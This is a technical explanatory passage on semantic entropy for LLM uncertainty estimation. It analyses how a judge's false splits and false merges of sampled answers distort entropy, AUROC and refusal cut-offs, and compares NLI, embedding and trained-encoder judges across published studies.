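If the system compares outputs exactly and each program always gives the same output for the same input, chains cause no problem and the clusters are the same whatever order the programs are compared in. A looser comparison, such as accepting numbers within 5% of each other, would bring the problem back.

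Matching signatures don't prove that two programs are functionally equivalent, because the programs may differ on an input that nobody tried. Five different whole-pound totals chosen at random from £1 to £100 include £50 only 5% of the time, so the two delivery functions would usually be put in the same cluster. Adding tests can split a cluster but can't join two clusters. No finite set of tests is enough in general. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) notes that exact functional equivalence is generally undecidable, so no algorithm can settle it for every pair of programs.

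Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, cluster programs by symbolic execution, which follows a program's possible paths using symbols instead of specific inputs. For the delivery functions, symbolic execution could directly compare the conditions "at least 50" and "more than 50" and show that they differ at 50. The method is practical only for some kinds of program.

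Whether two programs are equivalent also depends on which inputs count. With Python's default settings, `sum_recursive` stops with an error when n is 5,000, because it calls itself too many times, while `sum_loop` returns the correct total. The two are equivalent for a task that only needs numbers up to 100, but not for one that needs numbers in the thousands. A test outside the range the user cares about can therefore cause a false split.

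Bouchard and colleagues recommend running the code when good tests and a safe environment are available. Their language-model judge is meant for other cases, such as when a query needs a private database. A model could also write the tests, but they may miss the same cases as its programs. For example, a model that overlooks the £50 case in the function may also overlook it in the tests.

A model's sampled programs can also form a single cluster because they really do behave alike. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) uses the term *semantic collapse* for cases where all the sampled programs behave alike on the tests. Its procedure keeps drawing programs until one behaves differently or the budget runs out. If the user had asked only for "a £50 threshold for free delivery", both delivery functions would be reasonable, but a model might write `charge_b` every time. The entropy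 would correctly be zero, but the user might still get the wrong function.

### Why sentences are different

NLI models are trained on sentences, so putting most code answers in one cluster doesn't mean they do the same with prose. On TriviaQA, an NLI judge found more distinct meanings when the answering model was wrong than when it was right. NLI models do wrongly merge some short factual answers, but when answers are full sentences with extra detail, they often separate ones that mean the same.

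The remedy doesn't carry over directly to sentences either. *Code-MUE* (2026), which also clusters programs by running them, relies on code being executable, and the short and long answers about *The Origin of Species* can't be run. The nearest equivalent is to ask what each answer implies about a list of follow-up questions, such as who wrote the book and when it appeared. But a person or a model has to choose those questions, work out the replies and decide whether they match, so the comparison again depends on a judge.

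## How false splits and false merges change the scores

The model that wrote the answers looks more certain than it is when an NLI model puts eleven different programs in one cluster, and less certain when the NLI model separates "Paris" from "The capital of France is Paris." The table sorts the earlier cases by the error they cause. Some cases have no single right grouping, so a grouping can be an error for one user and not for another.

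| Answers | Grouping | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris." | Separate | False split |
| "20" and "twenty" | Separate | False split |
| 19 December and 20 December | Together | False merge |
| Free delivery from £50 and free delivery above £50 | Together | False merge |
| Elizabeth I and Elizabeth II, linked by "Queen Elizabeth" | Together | False merge |
| "1998" and "1 October 1998" | Either | Depends on the precision the user needs |
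| "Charles Darwin" and Darwin with the date 1859 | Either | Depends on whether the user will rely on the date |
| "Anna" and "last year's winner" | Either | Depends on which race the user meant |
| One of two prize winners and both of them | Either | Neither grouping represents partial agreement |

Knowing what the user wants is enough to group the answers about the launch date, Darwin and the race. It doesn't help with the prize winners, or with canal lengths of 100, 104 and 108 km when the user tolerates a 5% difference. In those cases, any clusters are only an approximation.

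In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) studied when a system should pass a question from a small language model to a larger one. They asked the small model for the capital of Australia, and nearly all its answers named Canberra, but several added invented details about the city's region or history. The judge correctly found no mutual entailment, so the entropy came close to its maximum. They fixed this by extracting a short final answer from each response and clustering only those, but this also removes any warning about the invented details.

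### What one error does to the entropy

Suppose two clusters hold shares $p$ and $q$ of the samples, and let $s = p + q$. Before a merge, they contribute $-p\ln p - q\ln q$ to the entropy. Afterwards, the combined cluster contributes $-s\ln s$. The merge therefore lowers the entropy by

$$-p\ln p - q\ln q + s\ln s = -p\ln\tfrac{p}{s} - q\ln\tfrac{q}{s} = s\,h\!\left(\tfrac{p}{s}\right),$$

where $h(r) = -r\ln r - (1-r)\ln(1-r)$ is the *binary entropy*, the entropy of two clusters with shares $r$ and $1-r$. Splitting a cluster of share $s$ into $p$ and $q$ raises the entropy by the same amount. The other clusters don't appear in the formula, so they have no influence on the size of the change.

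In Kuhn and colleagues' example, the two Paris answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.687, or about 0.618, which matches the drop in entropy from 0.943 to 0.325 when the two answers share a cluster.

The next table gives the change for several errors in a sample of ten answers.

| Sizes of the two clusters | Combined share | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
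| 5 and 1 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| 9 and 1 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 7 and 3 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| 5 and 5 | 1.0 | 0.69 |

Errors involving two large clusters change the entropy most, because the change grows with both $p$ and $q$. For a given combined share, the change is greatest when the clusters are equal in size. One error involving two clusters can change the entropy by at most ln 2, or 0.69, but several errors can add up to more. If a judge puts ten equivalent answers in ten clusters, the entropy rises from 0 to 2.30.

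Large clusters are also easier to merge by mistake if the system uses connected components, because one false match is enough to join them. Two clusters of five have 25 pairs between them, compared with one pair for two single answers. If a judge wrongly matched 2% of these pairs independently, it would merge the two clusters of five about 40% of the time. If the system instead compares each new answer only with the first answer in each cluster, a wrong verdict usually moves only one answer. But a judge tends to repeat its mistake on answers with the same wording, so a large group can still be misplaced.

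### Three questions, ten answers each

Suppose we ask a model three questions and sample ten answers to each.

- Question A asks for the capital of Australia. All ten answers are Canberra, but three add a sentence about the city, and the judge separates these from the seven short ones. The user wants only the name.
- Question B asks which planet has the most known moons. Nine answers are Saturn and one is Jupiter. The judge groups them correctly.
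- Question C asks for the date of the Battle of Hastings. Five answers are 14 October 1066 and five are 15 October 1066. The judge treats the two dates as equivalent.

| Question | Correct clusters | Judge's clusters | Entropy | Largest share | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 and 3 | 0 → 0.61 | 1.0 → 0.7 | 1 → 2 |
| B | 9 and 1 | 9 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.9 | 2 |
| C | 5 and 5 | 10 | 0.69 → 0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 2 → 1 |

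With correct clusters, the model is most consistent on A and least consistent on C. The judge's clusters reverse this order. Going by those clusters, a user with time to check only one answer would check Canberra, even though all ten samples agree on it, and would have no reason to check the date of the battle.

Hoche and colleagues divide such methods into two parts, an operator that compares pairs of answers and an aggregator that turns the comparisons into one number. A wrong comparison can affect every aggregator, but some more than others. A merge lowers the number of distinct answers by one, whether it joins two single answers or two clusters of five. This count is therefore less sensitive than entropy to an error between large clusters, but it also can't distinguish B's single stray answer from C's even split.

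Some errors don't change the share in the largest cluster. If the correct clusters have six, two and two members, merging the two small ones lowers the entropy by 0.28 but leaves the largest share at 0.6. A score that compares the samples with one fixed answer, as in Bouchard and colleagues' work on code, depends on which answer is used. For question A, the score would be 0.7 if the fixed answer were short and 0.3 if it were long.

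Clustering errors can also change the answer the user receives. Pishehvar and colleagues' system returns an answer from the largest cluster, as many systems do. Suppose six of ten sampled answers are Canberra and four are Sydney. If the judge splits the Canberra answers into two groups of three, Sydney becomes the largest cluster, and the system gives the wrong answer.

These figures use the definition of entropy, and they don't hold for the unweighted average over clusters in the 2023 paper by Kuhn and colleagues. That formula scores A at 0.78 with the judge's clusters and B at 1.20, so A stays below B. But even with correct clusters, it scores B (1.20) above C (0.69), although the model is more divided on C. As *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) points out, the average would be a correct estimate only if the clusters were drawn in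 proportion to their probabilities. A false split raises this score most when it separates a single answer from its cluster.

### What AUROC hides

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. A clustering error can have nearly this effect. Suppose 30% of the answers are long, whatever their meaning, and the judge always separates long answers from short ones. With enough samples, every cluster splits in the proportion 7 to 3. Splitting a cluster with share $s$ adds $0.61s$ to the entropy. Since the shares add up to 1, the score for every question rises by 0.61 and the ranking stays the same.

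In the three-question example, the ranking changes because the judge makes different errors on different questions. Suppose the model's final answers to A and B are right and its answer to C is wrong. Add question D, on which eight samples give the same wrong answer and two give another, for an entropy of 0.50. With correct clusters, both wrong answers have higher entropy than both right ones, so the AUROC is 1. The false split on A raises its entropy above D's, so one of the four pairs of right and wrong answers is in the wrong order and the AUROC falls to 0.75. The false merge on C puts two more pairs in the wrong order and lowers the AUROC to 0.25.

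Topic can affect the scores in a similar way. If a judge often merges nearby dates and splits explanations, a model will look too certain about history and too uncertain about biology. The scores may still rank questions well within each subject but not across subjects, and an AUROC computed separately for each subject would not reveal the problem.

Clustering errors that correlate with whether an answer is correct are harder to notice because they can raise the AUROC. Lamb and colleagues audited clusters of answers to Natural Questions and found that most of the errors were false splits of refusals. The model said in several wordy ways that it didn't know, and the judge treated these as different answers. If the grader marks refusals as wrong, these splits raise the AUROC by giving wrong answers high entropy, so correcting the clusters could lower it.

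Mistakes in the labels of right and wrong answers have their own effect. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* proves that if these mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, they pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share marked wrong that really are wrong. The paper's result simplifies to

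$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5).$$

With $a$ and $b$ both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.74. This shrinks the differences between methods but should not change the methods' ranking. But if the labelling mistakes are related to the score, they can favour some methods over others.

Answer length, like granularity, can affect both labels and clusters, though the proof concerns only labels. A grader that counts shared words may reject a correct answer for being longer than the reference, and the judge may split that answer from shorter ones that mean the same. The paper's experiments suggest that this is a practical risk. Answer length alone, used as an uncertainty score, was competitive with established methods when the grader was a word-overlap or embedding measure, but it ranked last when the grader was a language model.

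Researchers can check for this by reporting the AUROC of length, or of any other simple property, beside that of entropy. Pishehvar and colleagues compared entropy with question difficulty. On invented arithmetic problems, semantic entropy predicted the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. A score based only on the number of digits and operations in the question reached 0.839 and 0.830, so sampling and clustering ten answers added almost nothing. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, entropy reached a similar AUROC of 0.871 but a measure of difficulty reached only 0.649, a difference between the two cases that the AUROC of entropy alone would not have revealed.

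### Fixed cut-offs for refusing to answer

A system that refuses to answer when entropy exceeds a fixed cut-off needs accurate scores, not just the right ranking. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) tested such a system on 706 questions about medical images in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each answered every question 15 times, and each model judged mutual entailment between its own answers. The stricter of two cut-offs was 0.3 in base-10 logarithms, or about 0.69 in natural logarithms. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on the 334 that remained.

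Suppose a judge tended to separate long answers that mean the same, and this added 0.61 to every score. Without the error, a question whose answers truly split nine to six would score 0.67 and pass the cut-off. With it, a unanimous question would score 0.61 and still pass, but the system would refuse a question with one dissenting answer out of 15, which would score more than 0.8. The AUROC would be the same in both cases. False merges lower scores, so the system answers questions it should refuse.

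The same cut-off kept 499 questions for GPT-4.1, far more than for GPT-4o, although the two models had similar accuracy before filtering (54.8% and 51.7%). GPT-4.1 may have given more consistent answers. But each model judged its own answers, so GPT-4.1 may have been more likely to judge two answers equivalent. Using one judge to cluster both models' answers would distinguish between these explanations.

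It is safer to choose the cut-off from questions with known answers, using the same model, judge and sampling settings as in deployment. This accounts for a uniform shift in the scores, but not for errors that vary between questions. Refusing a fixed percentage of questions, those with the highest scores, also avoids the effect of a uniform shift, because which questions are refused depends only on the order of the scores. The area under the rejection accuracy curve, which Farquhar and colleagues report alongside AUROC, averages the accuracy of the remaining answers as the system rejects more of the most uncertain questions. It also depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't be used to detect a uniform shift.

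Calibration measures can reveal a shift because they test whether a stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* lists them separately from ranking measures such as AUROC. Bouchard and colleagues convert entropy to a confidence score by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1. For question A, the false split lowers this score from 1 to 0.73. If the model is nearly always right on such questions, a calibration measure will show that 0.73 is too low.

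### Too few samples and consistent mistakes

A low entropy on a wrong answer isn't always a clustering error. The table gives three possible causes and what would help with each.

| Cause of the low entropy | Would more samples help? | Would a better judge help? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge merges conflicting answers | Not usually | Yes |
| The conflicting answers haven't appeared yet | Yes | No |
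| The model gives the same wrong answer every time | No | No |

Suppose a model says Jupiter instead of Saturn 10% of the time. Ten samples will contain no Jupiter about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and the entropy is then zero even with perfect clusters. The average entropy over all possible samples of ten is 0.27, compared with 0.33 for the true probabilities. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found the same bias in practice in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. With the usual sample sizes, discrete semantic entropy was lower on average than an estimate based on 100 samples and token probabilities.

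More samples reduce this bias but don't correct the false split on question A. If the model adds a sentence 30% of the time and the judge keeps separating those answers from the rest, the estimated entropy approaches 0.61 as we draw more samples.

Corrections for small samples can even make false splits worse. One of the estimators that McCabe and colleagues consider uses a method from ecology for estimating how many species a survey has missed. If $n$ samples contain $k$ meanings, of which $f_1$ occur only once, the estimated total number of meanings is

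$$\frac{kn}{n - f_1}.$$

Suppose all ten answers are Canberra, but the judge groups the seven short ones together and puts each of the three long ones in its own cluster. Then $k$ is 4 and $f_1$ is 3, so the formula estimates 5.7 meanings when there is only one. The estimate is higher than 4 because the formula counts each falsely separated answer as evidence of meanings that haven't appeared. McCabe and colleagues propose a new estimator that takes the larger of this figure and another estimate, so it would give at least 5.7.

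Entropy can still rank questions well when it is underestimated. Pishehvar and colleagues used it to predict the small model's mistakes on 250 GSM8K problems, and the AUROC was 0.791 with three samples, 0.865 with five and 0.862 with ten. Five samples were about as good as ten for ranking, but a cut-off chosen with ten samples might not suit five, because the largest possible entropy is 2.30 with ten samples and 1.61 with five.

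When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the correct entropy is zero. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* gives the example of a mathematics question on which all the sampled answers reach the same wrong result. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The mean entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. The paper attributes this to models confidently repeating human misconceptions. That is a likely explanation, but the scores alone don't rule out false merges.

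The same ambiguity affects a larger comparison in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026). Among questions with a hallucinated answer, the share whose samples all fell into one cluster ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on a set of financial summaries. Strict mutual entailment would rarely group whole summaries together, so false merges may explain part of the 99%. Reading the answers in a sample of these clusters would show whether they conflict, which indicates a false merge, or repeat the same mistake.

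Token probabilities can help with both causes because they don't depend on the clusters. When all the samples fell into one cluster, uncertainty computed from these probabilities was typically higher for hallucinated answers than for other answers on six of the paper's seven data sets. But between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated answers in these clusters scored below the median for answers that weren't hallucinated.

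## How often the test errs, and what changing the judge does

To count a judge's false splits and false merges, a person has to decide which answers mean the same. Kuhn and colleagues did this for DeBERTa-large, the NLI model in their original method. They hand-labelled 300 cases from each of their two data sets, using answers from the 13-billion-parameter OPT, and compared their labels with DeBERTa's verdicts.

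The NLI model was right in 92.7% of the TriviaQA cases. For CoQA, the paper's main text gives 95.5% and its appendix gives 95.3%. The appendix figure is probably correct, because 286 correct verdicts out of 300 is 95.3%, and no whole number out of 300 rounds to 95.5%.

### What an accuracy of 93% means

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many labelled cases really were equivalent, which the paper doesn't report. On CoQA, a judge that called every pair equivalent might have scored well. The 30-billion-parameter version of OPT answered 82.3% of the CoQA questions correctly, and its ten answers per question formed about 1.36 clusters on average. If 36% of the questions had two clusters, with nine answers in one and one in the other, 7% of all pairs would differ in meaning, and that judge would be right 93% of the time. If the two clusters had five answers each, it would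 be right 80% of the time.

The TriviaQA figure is more impressive because its answers formed about 2.9 clusters per question, so far more pairs must have differed in meaning. But accuracy counts false splits and false merges together, even though they move entropy in opposite directions.

Small error rates also add up over many comparisons. Ten answers that all mean the same need nine comparisons, and if each has an independent 92.7% chance of being right, all nine are right only 51% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, because short answers often repeat word for word and a judge that fails on one wording will usually fail on it again. The errors are therefore probably concentrated in fewer questions, but the share of questions with a wrong cluster could still be well above 7%.

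The judge did much worse when the answers were bad. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at a sampling temperature of 0.5 on both data sets. At 1.5, many CoQA answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. The researchers labelled 100 of the judge's verdicts on such answers and found 61% correct, with a margin of error of about 10 points. At high temperatures on CoQA, entropy over strings did better than semantic entropy. People would also struggle to say whether two nonsensical answers mean the same, so some of the pairs the judge got wrong may have no clear correct verdict.

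When Bulian and colleagues had people compare answers with references, two ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time. If people agree at a similar rate about sampled answers, a judge with 93% accuracy matches one person's labels about as often as another person would.

### Comparing whole clusterings with a person's

Checking individual verdicts doesn't show how good the resulting clusters are. McCabe and colleagues compared complete clusterings. They had GPT-4 Turbo write questions with several right answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and kept 131 of them. GPT-4o mini answered each question 100 times, and one human annotator sorted the answers by meaning.

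The researchers compared each method's clusters with the annotator's in three ways.

- *Pairwise agreement* is the share of all pairs of answers on which the method and the annotator agree, whether they put the pair together or apart.
- The *Fowlkes–Mallows index* looks only at pairs placed together. If the method joins $P$ pairs, the annotator joins $Q$, and both join $T$ of the same pairs, the index is $T/\sqrt{PQ}$.
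- *Normalised mutual information* measures how much knowing an answer's cluster in one grouping tells us about its cluster in the other. It is 0 if it tells us nothing and 1 if the groupings are identical.

Suppose the annotator puts ten answers into clusters of seven and three. One method splits the seven into five and two, and another puts all ten in one cluster.

| Method's clusters | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information |
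|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2 and 3 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0 |

The second method's mistake is worse because it hides all the disagreement. The Fowlkes–Mallows index gives the two methods nearly the same score, while mutual information gives them clearly different scores.

The next table gives the results for questions where the annotator found more than one meaning. The embedding methods turn each answer into a vector and group the vectors with DBSCAN, which links nearby points directly or through chains of neighbours. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity, so a limit of 0.05 links answers with a similarity of at least 0.95.

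| Judge or method | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, entailment both ways | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NLI model, entailment both ways | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, distance up to 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, distance up to 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Embeddings, distance up to 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, distance up to 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

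The two entailment judges were almost equal on the first two measures. The language model's clusters were more informative about the annotator's clusters, but the model was judging answers it had written itself. The NLI model didn't receive the question in this test, which probably mattered little if the answers were full sentences or names of different things. Embeddings did about as well as entailment at the two strictest limits and much worse at the loosest.

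McCabe and colleagues also report mutual information for questions on which the annotator found only one meaning, but these figures are hard to interpret because mutual information isn't a useful measure when one grouping has a single cluster. A looser distance limit should normally help when all the answers belong together, yet the reported mutual information falls from 0.65 at the strictest limit to 0.25 at the loosest.

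The questions were also fairly easy to judge, since answers such as "Asia" and "Europe" are plainly different. It is harder to decide whether a full date means the same as the year alone, or whether a short answer means the same as a detailed one. Agreement with one annotator was about 0.85 on the easy questions, which gives little reason to expect better on hard ones.

### Choosing a judge by its results

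Farquhar and colleagues considered LLaMA 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, as well as DeBERTa-large. Hoche and colleagues cite that work for the view that switching between ready-made judges brings only limited improvement. GPT-4o mini and the NLI model have similar scores in the table above, which fits this view.

Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 as the judge for sentence-length answers and DeBERTa for biographies, where DeBERTa gave a higher AUROC on their training data. The main article doesn't report how large the differences between the judges were, so they may have been small.

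Choosing a judge by AUROC is also risky, because some clustering errors, such as splitting refusals, can raise AUROC. The judge with the highest AUROC may therefore not be the one whose clusters a person would agree with.

### Training a judge on right and wrong answers

Hoche and colleagues argue that ready-made judges perform alike because none was built for this task. They trained their own judge, the question-aware encoder described earlier, as follows.

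1. Llama 3.1 8B answered each of 3,160 NQ-Open questions ten times.
2. A larger language model, Qwen2.5 32B, compared each answer with the reference and marked it right or wrong.
3. The researchers kept the 1,720 questions that had at least two right answers and one wrong one.
4. For each question, they drew two right answers and a wrong one at random, and drew again in each round of training.

If $s^+$ is the similarity of the two right answers and $s^-$ is the similarity of the first right answer and the wrong one, the training minimises

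$$\max(0,\; s^- - s^+ + 0.2).$$

When $s^+$ is 0.9 and $s^-$ is 0.6, the gap is large enough and the loss is zero. When $s^-$ is 0.85, the loss is 0.15 and the encoder has to change.

They then used the encoder in place of the usual judge on six other data sets, three with text questions and three with questions about images. They tested each set with three models whose answers had not been used to train the encoder. Mean AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.726 for semantic entropy and from 0.612 to 0.724 for discrete semantic entropy. The encoder also took only 0.03 seconds per question, compared with more than a second for the usual judge, because it processes each answer once, whereas an NLI model processes the answers in pairs.

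The gain varied widely between data sets.

| Data set | Semantic entropy with NLI model | With trained encoder | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.577 | 0.840 | 0.263 |
| WebQuestions | 0.488 | 0.719 | 0.231 |
| OKVQA (images) | 0.643 | 0.733 | 0.090 |
| HotpotQA | 0.674 | 0.725 | 0.051 |
| VizWiz (images) | 0.644 | 0.675 | 0.031 |
| AdVQA (images) | 0.637 | 0.666 | 0.029 |

The two largest gains were on data sets where the NLI judge did little better than guessing, or slightly worse. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, semantic entropy with the NLI judge scored 0.458 on TriviaQA and 0.436 on WebQuestions, so it tended to rate right answers as more uncertain than wrong ones. One possible reason is that Phi-3.5-mini adds more detail when it knows a subject, and the judge treats differences in detail as disagreement.

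These are unusually weak baselines. Kuhn and colleagues reached 0.83 on TriviaQA with short answers and an ordinary NLI model, and Farquhar and colleagues averaged 0.79 over five data sets with one-sentence answers. Hoche and colleagues put no limit on the length or form of the answers. Their encoder's 0.840 on TriviaQA is close to what others had achieved with short answers and no special training. The studies used different models and graders, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that asking for brief answers might bring much of the same benefit. Hoche and colleagues didn't test the encoder on deliberately short answers.

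### How much of the gain comes from the judge?

Hoche and colleagues conclude that the way answers are compared limits these methods more than the formula applied afterwards. Their averages partly support this. Kernel language entropy, which uses degrees of entailment instead of clusters, lets us separate the effect of changing the comparison from that of changing the formula.

| | NLI model | Trained encoder |
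|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.677 | 0.756 |

Changing only the judge improves semantic entropy's score by 0.116. Changing only the formula improves it by 0.067, more than half as much, with the same NLI model and no training.

Raising the encoder's cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 also lifted the mean AUROC of discrete semantic entropy, from 0.656 to 0.751. This gain of 0.095 is almost as large as the 0.112 from replacing the NLI model at the paper's cut-off of 0.5, so a comparison between two judges also depends on their cut-offs. Hoche and colleagues kept 0.5 because choosing the best value from the test results would have favoured their own method.

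The 126 comparisons, 120 of which showed an improvement, cover seven scores, each tested on 18 combinations of model and data set. Only four of the scores originally used the NLI model, so only their 72 comparisons bear on mutual entailment. Another score, *token entropy*, measures uncertainty while the model writes a single answer and doesn't compare answers, so the encoder only changes how much weight each token gets. Token entropy on HotpotQA accounts for three of the six failures, one for each model. The remaining two scores are versions of one embedding method and share the same replacement, so 18 of the new results are counted twice.

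### Does the encoder recognise equivalent answers or correct ones?

The encoder may have learned to recognise correct answers, although the researchers never made that its explicit task. It was trained to bring together only pairs of right answers and to separate only pairs that contained a wrong one. It could therefore reduce its loss by learning what two answers have in common, or by learning the typical features of wrong answers, such as hedging, refusing or naming something implausible.

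The difference matters when a model repeats a mistake. Suppose all ten samples say that the capital of Australia is Sydney. A good judge of equivalence puts them in one cluster, so the entropy is zero and the method misses the error. An encoder that had learned to spread wrong answers across clusters would give a higher entropy and catch it. The AUROC would be better, but the entropy would no longer measure whether the answers agree.

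The encoder could still learn truth, even though it never receives a label as input and the training depends only on similarities between answers. The labels determine which similarities the training rewards, and an encoder can learn anything that helps to predict the labels. Hoche and colleagues reply that this setup forces the encoder to learn equivalence and not truth, but their direct evidence is a single pair of matching Madrid answers, which scored as high as the Paris pair.

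One of their experiments shows where the benefit comes from. They trained versions of the encoder with different negative examples, which are answers it learns to represent as dissimilar, and measured the mean AUROC of a similarity-based score.

| Training | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.679 |
| Right answers only, nothing to push away | 0.650 |
| Pushing away answers to other questions | 0.705 |
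| Pushing away wrong answers to the same question | 0.759 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained encoder appears only when the training contrasts right and wrong answers to the same question. Hoche and colleagues explain that such answers share a topic and often a sentence structure, so the encoder has to use the fact that differs. This is plausible and fits their finding that the encoder gives the most weight to the words that name the answer. But this training also best teaches the encoder what wrong answers look like.

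The version trained without the question still reached 0.742, which limits how much the encoder can rely on checking whether an answer suits the question. The encoder could still make this check without being given the question, since a full-sentence answer usually restates it.

A more direct test would have people label several hundred pairs of wrong answers as equivalent or different, then compare the encoder's similarity scores for those pairs with its scores for pairs of right answers. If equivalent wrong answers scored lower than equivalent right ones, the encoder would have learned something about correctness. Training it on human judgements of equivalence, with right and wrong answers among both the equivalent and the different pairs, would remove the problem but lose the recipe's main advantage, which is that it needs no such labels.

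### General sentence embeddings

A ready-made sentence encoder is the simplest alternative to an entailment judge. But it measures overall similarity, and answers that contradict each other can be very similar. On the pairs in which Hoche and colleagues had changed only the key fact, their encoder gave a mean similarity of 0.91 before training and 0.45 after.

Before training, the model gave a correct sentence and its bare reference answer a similarity score of only 0.36. It would therefore tend to rate "The capital of France is Paris" as closer to "The capital of France is Madrid" than to the single word "Paris". No cut-off can correct this, because any value low enough to match the Paris sentence with "Paris" would also match it with the Madrid sentence.

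The vectors inside the answering model have a similar weakness. They are shaped by the words the model has just produced, so two answers with the same ending have similar vectors. Hoche and colleagues found 491 pairs of right and wrong answers that ended in the same four words, such as two sentences naming different actors who "played the role in the film". The mean similarity within these pairs was 0.87.

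Yet the untrained sentence encoder had a mean AUROC of 0.679 across the 18 combinations, above the 0.610 of semantic entropy with the NLI model. A score based on degrees of similarity only needs samples that disagree to be somewhat less similar than samples that agree, so contradictory answers can still be close together. If all the samples are sentences of the same form, similarities of 0.91 for a contradiction and 0.98 for a paraphrase would be enough to separate the two.

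This may explain why embeddings did well in the test by McCabe and colleagues when the distance limit was strict. Contradictory pairs with a similarity of 0.91, or a distance of 0.09, are kept separate under a limit of 0.05 but grouped together under a limit of 0.15. The two studies used different encoders, whose similarities aren't directly comparable, so a limit that suits one may not suit the other. Anyone using embeddings needs labelled examples to set the limit.

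### Exact matching on short answers

When answers are very short, even comparing them as strings can work well. *Anchor and Check* tested eight models on six sets of 1,000 questions. Four sets had numbers or option letters as answers, which need no judge of meaning. For the other two, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which had short text answers, the paper required an exact match after ignoring capital letters, punctuation and articles.

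This rule separates "King George VI" from "George VI", so it makes many false splits. Yet, as the first section described, replacing it with a small NLI model lowered AUROCs by 1.1 to 2.6 points, and 8% of 200 audited merges were clearly wrong. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 5% to 13%.

If only 8% of the merges were clearly wrong, most of the others presumably repaired false splits, yet the AUROC still fell. One explanation is that false merges lower the AUROC more than false splits do. When a model can reliably answer a question, it often gives the answer in the same words every time, so strict matching does little harm to right answers. Wrong answers vary more, and a few false merges can hide the differences in meaning among them. Another explanation is that varied wording is a sign of uncertainty on short answers, so even correct merges discard useful information.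 Telling which effect was larger would require testing the wrong and correct merges separately.

The source of the sampled answers mattered more than the choice of judge. When *Anchor and Check* replaced some of a model's samples with answers from a model of another family, semantic entropy's AUROC rose by 1.7 to 4.0 points for the same number of calls. A second model is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes, so its answers can add disagreements that no judge could have found in the first model's samples alone.

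### Why the results differ

The NLI model was the weaker option in both substitution experiments, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Hoche and colleagues improved results a great deal by replacing it with a better judge of meaning, and *Anchor and Check* worsened results by adding it. The good results that Kuhn and colleagues had with a similar model are harder to reconcile with these findings.

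Answer length explains part of the difference. On unrestricted answers, an NLI model wrongly separates short answers from detailed ones, so a judge that ignores the details can correct many errors. On short answers, there are far fewer of these errors to correct, so the judge's wrong merges matter more. One-sentence answers are intermediate in length, which may be why ready-made judges seemed to perform alike on them. Program code is another exception. On Python, changing the judge and its instructions raised the AUROC from near chance to above 0.8.

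The measured effect of clustering with an NLI model also depends on the baseline. On TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues found that it improved the AUROC from 0.802 to 0.828, while *Anchor and Check* found a loss. Kuhn and colleagues started from entropy over strings, which has no clusters, whereas *Anchor and Check* started from clusters of matching strings, which already group repeated answers and simple variants. An NLI model can only add the remaining paraphrases to these clusters, along with its own errors.

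How researchers label answers as right or wrong can also favour one judge over another. Kuhn and colleagues normally counted an answer as right if its word overlap with the reference, measured by ROUGE-L, was above 0.3, but they also tried stricter rules.

| Data set and rule for a right answer | Entropy over strings | Semantic entropy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, overlap above 0.3 | 0.802 | 0.828 | 0.026 |
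| TriviaQA, exact match | 0.808 | 0.828 | 0.020 |
| CoQA, overlap above 0.3 | 0.753 | 0.767 | 0.014 |
| CoQA, exact match | 0.673 | 0.675 | 0.002 |

On CoQA, where right answers can take many forms, requiring an exact match almost removes the advantage of clustering by meaning. The rule marks many correct paraphrases as wrong, so recognising them earns no credit. Even the usual rule agreed with human labels on only 89% of 200 CoQA answers, compared with 96% on TriviaQA. The usual rule's labels on CoQA were therefore wrong about twice as often as the judge's verdicts.

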